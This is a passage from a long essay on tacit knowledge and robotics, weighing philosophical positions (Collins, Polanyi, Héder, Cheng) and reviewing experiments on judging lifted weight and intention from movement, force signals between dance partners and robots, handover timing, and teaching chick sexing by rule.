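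The philosopher Héder (2026), in *Knowing your robot*, argues that robots themselves have tacit knowledge, "at least on the level of animals". His reasons are that a robot has a centre where information and control come together, as an animal does, that it has properties a description of its physics and chemistry leaves out, and that it has little or no ability to explain what it does. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, reaches a similar conclusion about language models, using the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge.

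Collins would reject this because he holds that animals and machines do not share our social and intentional life and therefore know nothing, tacitly or otherwise. Héder's third ground is also weak by itself, since a sieve cannot explain what it does either. But people can write rules for robots without settling what robots know.

Héder also argues that program code expresses the programmer's knowledge, not the robot's. An auditor reading the training code for the bicycle would learn what the engineers had rewarded but would find no mention of a shimmy-turn. An auditor who approves a learned controller after reading its code has therefore reviewed the engineers' intentions. Héder adds that investigators can take a machine apart, reassemble it and slow it down. They cannot do this to a nurse, so a robot's tacit skill may be easier to study than a person's.

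### Driverless cars and the conventions of traffic

Collins thought that balancing was the easy part of riding a bicycle. The blog Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes a passage in which he argues that riding safely in traffic depends on unspoken conventions, which vary with place, time and culture and are "unknowable to any entity but humans". Lowney reports that Collins also argued that computers would never drive cars through traffic to a destination, and points out that cars now do this.

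Collins's claim therefore failed as a forecast. Lowney says Collins was "not really" wrong, because driving in traffic does involve a distinct kind of social skill. That defence gives up the claim that matters to engineers, that no machine could drive in traffic. It leaves the narrower claim that people cannot write the conventions down in full. To the extent that driverless cars learned the conventions from examples, they do not refute this claim.

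Collins has since changed his position. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he accepts that neural networks undergo something much closer to human socialisation than hand-written programs did, and that they might one day acquire the equivalent of an upbringing. In a 2026 article, he and Thorne argue that language models still lack access to the spoken exchanges of small groups of experts. A factory crew has such exchanges too, and a robot trained on recordings from other factories will not have been exposed to them.

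*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* argues that Collins had no good reason to posit knowledge that belongs to a group. On this view, people's capacity to understand one another is social, but it does not depend on knowledge they hold collectively. If so, a machine would not have to join a society in any deep sense, and might only need to interact enough with enough people.

An accident-free drive is poor evidence either way, because a car can avoid collisions without understanding local customs if it slows down and gives way whenever it is unsure. A better test would be to move the car, without retraining, to a city where drivers signal their intentions differently, and compare its driving with a human visitor's. Engineers could run the same test on a factory robot by moving it to another crew.

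Collins's argument still allows engineers to turn the greeting into a salute, a gesture with one fixed meaning. A raised hand on a factory floor might mean "stop", "thanks" or "hello". If the factory decides that a raised palm always means "stop", the robot can respond correctly without understanding the custom. Crane operators and the people who direct them already use standard hand signals for this reason. The drawback is that workers have to remember not to raise a palm to the robot to say thanks or hello.

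### Why some knowledge stays untold

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati complained in 2021, in Communications of the ACM, that engineers had become too fond of tacit knowledge. He agreed that systems should learn from examples to recognise faces, since nobody can explain how to do it. But he saw companies turning their standard operating procedures into data so that a system could relearn them. Researchers had likewise trained a system on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, a puzzle with simple rules. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to be told how the company works and insists on learning by watching.

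Kambhampati thought this habit made systems less safe and harder to challenge. He cited a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. Surgical marks on the skin beside harmless moles easily misled it, and a doctor could have told it to ignore ink if it had accepted instructions. Likewise, engineers who know how much force a hand can bear should not leave a robot to learn this from recordings. Kambhampati's advice assumes that the explicit knowledge is good, but the robot dropped objects when Li and colleagues tested an explicit one-newton release rule.

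Two papers from 2026 disagree about knowledge that people cannot simply put into words. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, divides a skill into a part that rules can capture and a more valuable part that they never can. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on the blade's depth, which depends on the force he has just used, which depends on the angle of his wrist. Because every quantity depends on the others, Cheng argues, no set of if-then rules, however long, can describe the cut. Cheng therefore rejects Collins's view that cyclists could use the physics of cycling to ride if they were fast enough.

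Cheng's main argument is that people cannot completely explain a language model. Cheng reasons that a complete explanation would be a set of readable rules, and so an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s from interviews with specialists. Since expert systems are weaker than language models, the explanation can't be complete. The weak step is the comparison, because the limits of the expert systems people built do not establish that every possible set of rules would be weaker than a language model.

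The claim about interdependent quantities has a similar problem. Cheng counts mathematical formulas among the tools that must fail, but the bicycle formula relates radius, speed and lean at every value. Such formulas may be hard to find for a butcher's cut, but Cheng does not prove that none exist.

Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, deny that tacit knowledge is a separate store at all. For them it is a way of running a single memory, and they demonstrate this with a program that searches a large graph of who taught whom. Records in the program's memory sometimes collide at the same address, and the program can either repair the collisions or tolerate them. When it tolerates them, each step of a search has a confidence slightly below 1, typically about 0.997, and the program multiplies these values along a path:

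confidence after *n* steps ≈ 0.997ⁿ

A path's score is about 0.97 after 10 steps and about 0.85 after 56. The search therefore favours direct routes, although no record in the memory contains such a preference. When the program repairs every collision, each step has a confidence of exactly 1 and is fully checkable, but every path then scores 1, and the preference that an investigator might have wanted to check disappears. Chuma and colleagues compare this to Polanyi's faltering pianist.

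Chuma and colleagues distinguish *contingently* tacit information, which a new question can bring out while the system runs as before, from *regime-bound* tacit information, which exists only while the system runs in a particular way. Collins's relational knowledge is contingently tacit, and his somatic knowledge is regime-bound. Even regime-bound information can be described from outside, as the formula above shows. Similarly, physics can describe how a cyclist balances even though the cyclist cannot. This fits the bicycle better than Cheng's account does. The example is modest, though, because "prefer shorter routes" is easy to write down. Chuma and colleagues concede that their case rests on searches where the program's preference differs from counting steps, and they have not yet measured where those differences occur.

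Cheng's pessimism leads to a conventional view of safety. Cheng argues that if nobody can see what a system's valuable part is doing, people should rely on external limits that work regardless of what happens inside the system, as they do with nuclear weapons. For a robot, that means written limits on force, speed and access. Someone who thinks nobody can ever write down the skill of handing over a wrench therefore has more reason to want a written limit on the robot's grip force.

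### How each position changes the five predictions

Collins's account adds a follow-up to the prediction that experts leave cues off their lists. If a nurse omits a cue, a better-informed interviewer should ask again, because the cue may be only relational. If that fails, instruments may find it. If the cue's meaning differs between wards, instruments will record the cue but not establish what it means. The prediction that a rule helps only those who can already recognise its cases looked weakest for numeric limits, but it should hold for rules that rest on custom, such as "do not crowd the patient".

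Thornton's objection limits what the predictions can prove without refuting them. Even if experts omit half of their cues and novices learn more from watching than from reading, an engineer with a force plate could still describe the hazard completely. Evidence about what people can describe must therefore be kept separate from evidence about what instruments can detect.

Héder and Lowney give reasons to extend the predictions to robots. Engineers who list the cues that a learned controller "must" be using will probably miss some, and they can check by hiding one input at a time. Lowney's argument also implies that a checklist derived from a trained network will perform worse than the network and will need new exceptions whenever the robot's surroundings change.

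Kambhampati would expect instructions to work better than examples wherever someone can already state the answer. Stating a weight limit, for instance, teaches it faster than an hour of watching handovers. A fair experiment would therefore score the facts an instructor can state separately from the feel of the handover, since a single overall score could hide opposite results.

Cheng's position goes further than the prediction that a list of separate cues does worse than the whole pattern, because it implies that formulas relating the cues must fall short too. The success of Li and colleagues' three-force condition poses a problem for that view. Cheng could answer that the condition still failed occasionally, but an incomplete rule can still be good enough to use.

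Chuma and colleagues distinguish observing a skill from changing how it runs, which makes the prediction about explicit control more precise. Making a pianist direct each finger should harm the playing, but filming the fingers should not. Engineers can likewise log a controller's internal values without altering its behaviour, but if they replace the controller with rules they can read, the robot may lose the skill they wanted to inspect.

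## Experiments on how people read bodies by sight and touch

Filming a skilled movement does not disturb it, so researchers can record people moving, show the recordings to observers, and compare what the observers perceive with what the recordings contain. Most of this work uses harmless everyday acts, such as lifting a box, reaching for a bottle or handing someone an object. Several studies of touch use dancers, who guide each other with their hands.

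### Judging a weight by watching someone lift it

Runeson and Frykholm (1981), in *Visual perception of lifted weight*, tested whether observers can judge the weight of a box from the lifter's movements alone. An actor in dark clothes lifted and carried boxes of different weights. Bright tape marked the actor's joints and the corners of the box, so observers of the videotape saw only 21 moving patches. This technique, called a point-light display, removes the face, the straining muscles and the sounds of effort but keeps the movements.

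For every extra kilogram in the box, the 26 observers' estimates rose by 0.87 kilograms on average, where perfect judgement would give 1. The estimates scattered around this line with a standard deviation of 3.8 kilograms. In a second experiment, estimates by people who watched the lifts live had a slope of 1.00 and a scatter of 3.1 kilograms. When people lifted the boxes themselves, the scatter fell to 2.0 kilograms but the slope rose to 1.20, so they exaggerated the differences between boxes. A robot that judged weight from kinematics as accurately as the point-light observers could tell a light load from a heavy one, but its errors would be too large for it to enforce a lifting limit.

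Runeson and Frykholm first ran pilot studies in which observers saw the actors normally. According to a blog post about the research, also titled *Visual perception of lifted weight* (2025), when these observers were asked how they had judged the weights, most mentioned facial expressions, visible muscle strain, or sounds from the actor or the box. Only some mentioned how the body moved, although the later experiment showed that movement was enough to judge the weights.

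The pilot observers could see the actors' faces and may have relied on them, as they said, rather than using movement without knowing it. The point-light experiment shows that people can judge weight from movement alone, but not that they do so when they have other cues. Valenti and Costall (1997), in *Visual Perception of Lifted Weight From Kinematic and Static (Photographic) Displays*, found in six studies that people could also distinguish lifted weights using still pictures. Still pictures show positions and angles but not speed, so some of the information may be in the lifter's posture. An engineer can conclude from the 1981 experiments that joint positions contain information about weight, but not how to calculate the weight, because the experiments did not identify the pattern that observers use.

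Runeson and Frykholm also asked an actor to pretend that a box was heavier than it was. According to *The Effect of Blurred Perceptual Training on the Decision Making*, a study of football referees that recounts this work, observers of the point-light display could tell that the actor was pretending. The study also describes experiments in which badminton players watched an opponent's feints. The feints worked when the players saw ordinary video, but less well when they saw only points of light.

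Practice makes a pretence harder to detect. In *Magically deceptive biological motion*, a novice and an expert magician either took a coin from one hand with the other or only pretended to. The novice's hand followed a measurably different path during the pretence, and observers could detect signs of the trick even after the moment of the false grasp. The expert's movements varied less. A robot that helps people out of bed might therefore detect a patient who is pretending to be steady for the first time, but miss one who has hidden a weak knee for years.

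### Pouring or drinking

A person's next action is harder to judge than the weight of a box, because it has not happened yet. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016), Cavallo, Koul and colleagues asked 17 people to reach for a glass bottle, either to pour water into a small glass or to drink from the bottle. Nine infrared cameras tracked 20 small markers on each person's hand, 100 times a second. From these recordings the researchers calculated 16 features at ten points in each reach, including the speed and height of the wrist, the gap between thumb and index finger, and the tilt of the back of the hand. They ignored everything after the hand had closed on the bottle.

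The researchers then used a linear classifier to distinguish the two intentions. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the movement "pour" or "drink" depending on which side of a boundary the total falls. They tested it by leaving out one case at a time, fitting the weights to the rest, and classifying the omitted case. The classifier was right 92.3% of the time, so the movement before the grasp contained plenty of information about what would follow. But if the cases were single movements, as they seem to have been, the classifier had already trained on other reaches by the same person. A robot working with someone new would not have that data.

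The researchers next tested whether people could see the difference. They chose the 50 most typical reaches of each kind from half of their 512 recordings. Eighteen new participants watched video clips of these reaches that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle. They chose "drink" or "pour" and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

Cavallo and colleagues scored the answers by the area under the curve, a measure that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of favouring one answer. It works as follows:

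1. Each answer and its confidence rating together give one of eight grades, from "certainly pouring" to "certainly drinking".
2. The researcher sets a cut-off between two grades and counts everything above it as "drinking". The share of real drinking clips above the cut-off is the hit rate, and the share of pouring clips above it is the false-alarm rate.
3. Moving the cut-off through all seven positions gives seven pairs of rates. Plotting hits against false alarms gives a curve.
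4. The area under this curve is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

The area is also approximately the probability that an observer graded a randomly chosen drinking clip as more drink-like than a randomly chosen pouring clip. The observers' average was 0.608, so they would order such a pair correctly about 61 times in 100, which is reliably but only slightly better than chance.

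Seventeen other people watched all 256 clips in that half of the recordings, not just the typical ones. Their average area under the curve was 0.531, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. They answered correctly 51.9% of the time, and the classifier's 92.3% should be compared with this figure because the area under the curve is a different measure.

The comparison is still unfair to the observers. The classifier had precise three-dimensional positions from nine cameras, while the observers had flat video from one side at 25 frames a second, or about 26 frames for an average reach. However, *What Will I Do Next?* (2017) found that, on recordings of people grasping a bottle for one of four purposes, programs working from ordinary video did as well as programs working from motion capture. *Predicting Human Intentions from Motion Only* (2016) describes the clips, which lasted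 about a second, showed only the arm and the bottle, and ended at the grasp. Flat video can therefore contain enough information, so the missing third dimension probably does not explain why people did so badly.

The classifier also had an advantage in training. It learned from hundreds of labelled movements, while the observers saw a few complete examples for practice and then received no feedback. Other experiments have tested whether verbal instruction could close the gap.

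Cavallo and colleagues also worked out which features the observers were using, without asking them. They fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the measurements, to the observers' answers. Observers tended to answer "pour" when the wrist stayed lower than about 14 centimetres above the table and the back of the hand had a certain tilt, and "drink" when the wrist was higher and further to one side. The tree predicted only about 60% of the answers set aside for testing. But the researchers also used it to choose 100 clips that should be easy, from the half of the recordings that nobody had yet watched. New observers got 67.7% of these right, close to the 69.7% that the tree had predicted. The researchers had therefore expressed part of the observers' skill, and some of their mistakes, as explicit rules.

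### Information present and information read

The gap between the classifier and the observers shows that a movement can contain more information than people take from it. Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023), in *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, measured the two quantities separately, calling them *encoding* (the information present in a movement) and *readout* (the information that a particular observer reads from it). They described each of 60 reaches by 64 numbers, 16 features in each of four stretches of the movement, and used the same kind of formula for both:

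probability of "pour" = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₆₄*x*₆₄))

Each *x* is one of the measurements, each *w* is its weight, and *b* is a constant. The researchers measured encoding by choosing the weights that best predicted what the person reaching did next, and readout by choosing the weights that best predicted one observer's answers. An observer who used every informative feature as well as possible would have weights proportional to the encoding weights.

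The encoding formula separated the reaches perfectly, which proves little on its own because a formula with 64 adjustable weights can separate almost any 60 cases. More convincingly, the information was concentrated in three features that fitted the earlier findings: wrist height, the wrist's sideways path and the tilt of the back of the hand. Most of the 20 observers used the height, many made weak use of the sideways path, and only a few used the tilt.

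Scaliti and colleagues also found that people read intentions without being asked to. An hour before the observers judged the reaches, they had seen the same clips in a different task. Each clip led into a photograph of a man drinking or pouring, and observers only had to press a button to indicate which. They responded faster when the reach matched the photograph. The match also affected where they first looked, about 0.2 seconds after the photograph appeared, whereas deliberate judgements of the reaches took more than 0.6 seconds. The effect grew with the amount of information each observer read from a clip, but did not depend on the amount the clip contained.

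This resembles Polanyi's subsidiary awareness, since the observers relied on the reach to attend to the photograph. They had some reason to notice the reach, because it matched the photograph in three trials out of four. They also had some sense of how well they were doing, since in the later task they were more confident about clips from which they had read more. Scaliti and colleagues did not report asking the observers which features they had used.

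The difference between encoding and readout affects how to label training data. If people watch clips and label each reach, a controller trained on their labels will learn to use the cues they noticed, and will probably neglect the tilt of the hand as they did. If the labels record what the person reaching actually did next, the controller can learn to use all the information in the movement. Labels of the second kind are easy to collect for pouring and drinking, but collecting them for stumbles means waiting for people to fall.

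In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) doubted that people read much from such movements in ordinary life. Their videos showed the whole upper body of a person across a table reaching for a cup, either to drink from it or to move it. Four actors used four different cups and wore hats that hid their eyes, so that observers could not see them look at the place where the cup would go. In the laboratory, 30 observers had a median score of 50.8%, which gave only very weak evidence that they could tell the two intentions apart. In a later preregistered online experiment, 50 observers averaged 46.9%. The data were about 25 times more probable if people cannot beat chance at this task than if they can.

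The average score of 46.9% is about three standard errors below chance. The researchers had planned to test only for scores above chance and did not pursue this result. Perhaps the observers responded to something in the movements but took it for a sign of the wrong action. Everyone watched the same 64 clips, so a few misleading reaches could have lowered many people's scores.

Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure the movements, so they could not say whether the information was missing or the observers failed to read it. They noted that Cavallo and colleagues' observers had also failed with the full set of clips. The two experiments agree more than their titles suggest. People watching a stranger's reach from the side can read the intention if the reach is typical of that intention, but mostly cannot if it is an ordinary reach. So an engineer should not assume that a human colleague would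 have known from the arm alone what the worker reaching for the wrench was about to do. The colleague could also draw on the worker's gaze, the state of the job and what had happened in the last ten minutes.

### Small forces between hands

Touch is easier to study than sight in one respect, because a sensor between two hands records everything that passes through it. In *Small forces that differ with prior motor experience can communicate movement goals*, Sawers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2017) had 22 pairs of people step forwards and backwards together while holding handles with force sensors inside. Both partners wore blindfolds and earphones. The leader heard a beat and knew the steps, some of which followed unpredictable computer-generated sequences. The follower heard white noise and knew only to keep their position relative to the leader by feel.

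All the pairs managed it to some degree, using forces that the researchers put at 10 to 30 newtons; the three-kilogram wrench weighs about 30. Almost all the force acted along the line of walking. Pairs of professional dancers used more force than pairs of beginners. In the unpredictable sequences, the peak force averaged 15.8 newtons between two experts and 6.5 between two novices. A designer who assumed that skilled partners always use less force would have set the robot's forces too low. The size of the forces did not change as partners became better synchronised over the session.

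A follower might move because they read the force as a signal or because it pushes them along. Wu, Hackney and Ting (2024) compared the two explanations in *Low-force human–human hand interactions induce gait changes through sensorimotor engagement*. One expert dancer walked backwards while holding handles with each of ten novices, who walked forwards. Only the expert knew whether the aim was to slow the novice's steps, quicken them or leave them unchanged. The novices slowed their steps by 29% or quickened them by 18%, with forces below 20 newtons.

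The researchers calculated the power passing through the hands and compared it with the power needed for walking. The hands supplied between 0.009 and 0.137 watts per kilogram of body weight, while walking at those step lengths takes between 0.248 and 0.894. For a 70-kilogram person, the hands supplied at most about 10 watts of the 17 to 63 needed. Depending on the trial, propelling the walker would have taken between 3 and 700 times as much power as the hands supplied. The novices must therefore have done most of the work themselves, in response to a signal. In trials where the hands supplied about a third of the necessary power, the push may also have helped a little.

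On average, the expert pushed gently against the novices with 3.1 newtons to slow them and pulled gently with 2.3 newtons to speed them up. Any robot with a force sensor could follow the explicit rule that a pull means faster and a push means slower. But the robot in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* treated a similar pull, of three newtons, as a request to let go of the object it was handing over, so a robot that both walks with people and hands them things must identify which task it is doing before it can interpret the force. The rule also leaves out how the expert changed her arm's response to suit each novice. She was the only expert in the experiment, so another dancer might have done this differently.

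### The robot dance partner

In *Evaluation by Expert Dancers of a Robot That Performs Partnered Stepping* (2015), Chen, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave a robot one explicit rule for reading a partner's hands and asked experts to judge the result. The robot, Cody, had a wheeled base and two arms and weighed about 160 kilograms. The experts were ten dancers who each had at least ten years' experience and had taught partner dancing. They wore blindfolds, so they could judge the robot only by touch, and led it three steps one way and three back, four times, to a drum beat.

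The rule set the speed of the robot's base in proportion to the total force on its hands:

*v* = *c* · *F*

Here *F* is the force in newtons, *v* is the speed in metres per second and *c* is the gain, which sets how fast the robot moves for a given force. Chen and colleagues used two gains, 0.02 and 0.01 metres per second per newton. At the higher gain, a push of 20 newtons moves the robot at 0.4 metres per second. At the lower gain, the same push moves it at 0.2 metres per second, and the dancer has to push with 40 newtons to reach 0.4.

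They also varied the stiffness of the arms between 543 and 2,050 newtons per metre. If an arm behaves like a simple spring, a 20-newton force moves the hand 3.7 centimetres at the lower setting and 1 centimetre at the higher. Each dancer tried all four combinations three times, for a total of 120 trials. After each trial, the dancer rated the robot on 14 statements such as "was too heavy" and "understood how far I wanted it to go".

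The dancers preferred the higher gain. They found the robot lighter, easier to move with and easier to communicate with, and they thought it had a better sense of the speed and distance they wanted. They walked at about the same speed in all conditions, but with the higher gain they needed only 53% to 56% of the force, close to the half that the formula implies. The stiffness of the robot's arms made no significant difference to any rating, although the robot lagged less when its arms were stiffer. Its average lag was 224 milliseconds, about the same as other researchers had measured between two people walking together by sight.

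The dancers' ratings, such as "heavy" and "easy to move with", also correlated with quantities that instruments could measure. Dancers gave better ratings in trials with less force at the hands, a shorter lag, and a larger and steadier distance between themselves and the robot. These results deserve some caution because the researchers tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests, and treated 120 trials from ten people as 120 independent observations.

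The dancers' ratings were almost unrelated to how steadily they kept to the beat, even though eight of the ten mentioned timing with the music or moving together when asked what counts as dancing. They could still be right that timing matters. Chen and colleagues measured the timing of the dancers' own feet, which barely varied, so any connection with the ratings would have been hard to detect.

At the end, six dancers agreed that the robot was a good follower, five that it was fun to dance with and four that they had been dancing with it. One had not expected a robot to follow as well as some human dancers, or better. Others missed emotion, variety or creative freedom. A rule with one number reproduced enough of a follower's skill to satisfy most of the experts that the robot could follow, but only in a task with one direction of travel and no surprises.

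Under this rule, the force fell to zero and the robot stopped if the dancer let go, which is a useful safety property. A rule that simulated a human partner's momentum might have felt more natural, but the robot would have kept rolling. However, if a dancer stumbled and pushed the robot with 100 newtons, the formula would make it move at 2 metres per second, because the rule does not distinguish accidental pushes from deliberate ones. A real dance robot would need a separate limit on speed.

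Comfort and stability also conflict. In 5 of the 120 trials, the robot seemed to rock back and forth briefly, and when the experimenter noticed this, she asked the dancer to hold on more lightly or let go. Raising the gain makes instability more likely, and Chen and colleagues note that nobody can yet reliably predict which gains will be stable with a human partner. An engineer who adjusted the robot to maximize the dancers' ratings could therefore make it unstable. Ratings were a poor guide to safety in Li and colleagues' handovers too, where participants liked the rule that led to dropped objects. Engineers can have a robot treat pushes as corrections and learn from them, but someone must still decide which pushes count as corrections.

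### When to let go

People who hand over an object use sight and touch together, and each supplies information that the other cannot. Kopnarski, Rudisch and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the invisible*, had 20 pairs of people pass each other an object whose total weight was set to 400, 700 or 1,000 grams, in an unpredictable order, by a weight hidden inside. Neither person knew the weight beforehand. The researchers measured how fast each person's grip force first rose, because this initial rise is planned before the fingers feel the load.

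The givers did not know the object's weight before lifting it, and their grip force rose at about the same rate for every weight, between 103 and 106 newtons per second. The receivers had not yet held the object either, but they had watched the giver pick it up, and their grip force rose at 78, 85 and 89 newtons per second for the light, medium and heavy object. The givers had revealed the weight by taking longer to raise heavier objects after touching them (249, 311 and 383 milliseconds on average) and by lifting them a little more slowly.

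A camera or a force sensor could measure both cues. The delay grew by roughly 22 milliseconds for every extra 100 grams, which is a usable rule of thumb for these objects. It would work less well between strangers, because delays varied more between people than they did with weight. The standard deviation for the heavy object alone was 135 milliseconds. Kopnarski and colleagues also expect the cue to weaken when givers know the weight in advance, as a worker who uses the same wrench all day would. They used only the receivers' grip to infer what the receivers anticipated. Receivers also take the object from a hand rather than a table, which might explain part of the difference between the two roles.

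Controzzi, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Humans adjust their grip force when passing an object*, studied the moment of release. Fourteen people held out a small object, and an experimenter took it from them at a slow, medium or fast speed. When the givers could see, they began to loosen their grip about 5 milliseconds after the experimenter's fingers touched the object, compared with 108 milliseconds when they were blindfolded. No one can feel a touch and respond to it within 5 milliseconds, so the givers who could see must have predicted the contact from the approaching hand. They also let go faster when the hand approached faster.

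*A systematic review of handover actions in human dyads* found only four studies that had recorded grip forces in human handovers. In two of them, givers released the object later when they could not see, and one of these also found that wearing a glove did not delay release. *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers* adds that the receiver's grip becomes stronger than the giver's before the load shifts. The paper proposes letting go once the load begins to shift. The receiver's stronger grip by then helps explain why this rule is reasonably safe, but waiting for the shift makes a robot slower than a person who can see.

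In a second experiment, Controzzi and colleagues replaced the giver with a robot hand that opened along a smooth curve resembling the human one:

*G*(*t*) = *G*₀ · (1 − 3(*t*/*T*)² + 2(*t*/*T*)³)

*G*₀ is the starting grip force, 6.5 newtons, and *T* is the time the hand takes to let go completely. The grip falls to 5.5 newtons after a quarter of that time, 3.25 after half and about 1 after three quarters. The hand started to open when the force at its wrist passed either 0.34 newtons, which took 29 milliseconds, or 0.8 newtons, which took 74. Eleven people rated different combinations of trigger and release time. They preferred the quicker releases, and for medium-length handovers they also preferred the more sensitive trigger. Almost none of them found even the fastest release too early.

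Every person in this experiment had come to take the object, so false alarms could hardly occur, and the results don't show that the most sensitive trigger is best. Chance touches caused drops even under Li and colleagues' one-newton rule, which is less sensitive than either of these triggers. People can safely start letting go at the first contact because they have watched the hand arrive, so a robot that copies their timing without their eyesight copies only part of the skill. *Object Handovers* divides the responsibility in a way that suits a safety rule. The receiver decides the timing, and the giver, who normally grips harder than necessary, keeps the object safe.

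### Few of these experiments involve danger

None of the participants in these experiments had to recognise an accident about to happen. Ethics committees discourage researchers from making people stumble while they hold heavy tools. *Does Observation of Postural Imbalance Induce a Postural Reaction?* comes nearest. Its 20 observers watched a point-light display of a gymnast struggling to balance on a metal cord. The study tested whether the sight affected the observers' own posture, not whether they could tell that the gymnast was about to fall.

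Another limitation is that observers usually choose between only two answers. An observer who knows that the bottle is for either pouring or drinking doesn't have to consider anything else a hand might do with it, whereas nobody on a factory floor is given a list of possible actions. Scaliti and colleagues think their results may extend to three or four possibilities, with context ruling out the rest.

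The two answers were also equally common, whereas dangerous movements are rare. Suppose one movement in a thousand is a stumble, and a stumble detector is right 92.3% of the time, like the bottle classifier, for both stumbles and other movements. In a thousand movements, it would probably catch the one stumble but also raise about 77 false alarms, so workers would soon want to switch it off.

The touch experiments are similarly narrow. They used steps forwards and backwards, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether their results would apply to other dances, other kinds of people or a robot that leads. A force that guides a healthy dancer through a step might unbalance a frail patient.

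### Two predictions so far

The prediction that experts leave out cues they use has some support, but less than one might expect after four decades of research. The pilot observers in 1981 come closest to testing it, but they were not experts in lifting. Their responses show only that most of them failed to mention a cue that would have been sufficient, not that they had used it. Cavallo, Scaliti and their colleagues inferred the important cues from observers' choices and did not compare them with a list made by the observers.

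The prediction overlooked cues that experts have never learned to read, such as the tilt of the hand that most observers missed in the experiments. Even an expert who could report every cue they use would leave these out, so an engineer who wants a complete list should measure the movement as well as interview the expert. The cues found by measurement were ordinary quantities such as heights, delays and forces, so people's failure to mention a cue is poor evidence that nobody can write it down.

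The results count against the prediction that a list of separate cues does worse than the whole pattern, at least for pouring and drinking. The linear classifier only weighted features and added them up, so it was a checklist with carefully chosen weights, and it far outperformed people who watched the whole movement. Polanyi could reply that some of its features already describe relations, such as the thumb's position relative to the rest of the hand. He could also point out that people plainly see the weight of a lifted box, though the original experiments did not establish which combination of joint movements reveals it. Cody followed well using a formula shorter than any checklist, but it had only one kind of movement to follow.

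None of these experiments gave people using the checklist and people watching the whole movement both the same clips and the same training, which a fair test would require.

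## Experiments on putting perceptual skill into words

Nobody told the observers in the bottle experiments to watch the tilt of the hand, so it is unclear whether that advice would have improved their guesses. Psychologists have tested similar advice in other skills, including one that many practitioners said they could not explain.

### Telling male chicks from female

Egg producers have no use for male chicks and want to remove them before paying to feed them. In chicks a few hours old, the sexes differ in a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, inside the vent. Professional sexers open the vent with their fingers, look for about half a second, and sort around 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. Horsey reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. One told a colleague, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

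The psychologist Irving Biederman had studied a published set of 18 pictures of the bead, on and off, for almost twenty years without finding the difference between males and females. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes how he and a colleague found it by visiting Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They asked Carlson to circle the part of each picture that mattered, then compared the shapes inside the circles. Male beads bulged outwards, while female beads were flat or curved inwards. When they sketched this contrast, Carlson agreed that it was the right one.

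Several of the sexers already used words that captured part of the rule, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy". These words would not have helped Biederman, who did not know which of the many lumps and folds they applied to. Carlson's circles showed where to look, which narrowed the gap that Polanyi saw in teaching by pointing.

Biederman and Shiffrar then tested the rule on 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. Everyone sorted the 18 pictures, half of which showed males. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that described how to find the bead and compared the male bead to a ball or a watermelon, and the female bead to an upside-down pine tree or something flat. When this group sorted the pictures again in a new order, its accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The other group, at a different university, sorted the pictures twice without instructions,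 and its accuracy fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals, who had worked full time for 24 years on average, scored 72%.

After the instruction, the novices also had trouble with much the same pictures as the professionals. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated the share of each group that got each picture right, then correlated these shares across all 18 pictures. The correlation between novices and professionals was .21 before the instruction and .82 after it. The similar mistakes suggest that the novices were now using much the same cue as the professionals, whereas a high score alone could have come from a different method that also worked.

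### Rare chicks and live chicks

The instructed novices scored higher than the professionals on the pictures, but they could not have taken over the professionals' jobs. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals remembered having seen pictures of this kind. When Biederman and Shiffrar reweighted the scores by how often each type occurs in commercial flocks, the professionals rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices to 89.8%. Both scores were still below the 99.4% that the professionals reported as their best accuracy at work.

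Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that the photographs caused the rest of the gap. A sexer who is unsure about a live chick can vary finger pressure and watch the bead change shape, much as Li and colleagues' robot moves an object to test a grip. A photograph doesn't allow this, and it can also mislead. In one picture, a female's bead faced the camera and seemed to bulge, and all five professionals called the chick male. The sheet also didn't explain how to hold a chick and open its vent quickly without injuring it.

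The sexers estimated that it took them 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and 3.3 years to reach their best. They spent most of the extra time learning rare types in which the bead's shape is hard to see. Their pay helps to explain why they kept improving. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and deducted 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right 97.2% of the time to break even. Someone with 95% accuracy would have owed the hatchery eight dollars for every thousand chicks. A short written rule can replace much of the early learning in a job like this, but the employer may care most about the exceptions.

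None of the sexers recalled seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds, and experts then checked their sorting. Biederman and Shiffrar thought an album of rare types, with the important features marked, would have saved the sexers a lot of time, but did not test this.

The rule could be so short because one contrast settles most cases, a bulge usually looks like a bulge from any angle, and the novices could already tell round from pointed. In Biederman and Shiffrar's second example, which uses seven tanks, a turret with a completely curved rear belongs to a Warsaw Pact tank and any other turret to a NATO one. They warn that people find it extremely hard to learn rules that combine features, such as "six wheels on the ground and a curved hatch cover". Software can handle combinations easily, so a rule too complicated to teach to a person can still be suitable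 for a robot. A stumble is also harder to specify than a bead because it unfolds over time and in several parts of the body, and nobody has yet found one contrast that identifies it.

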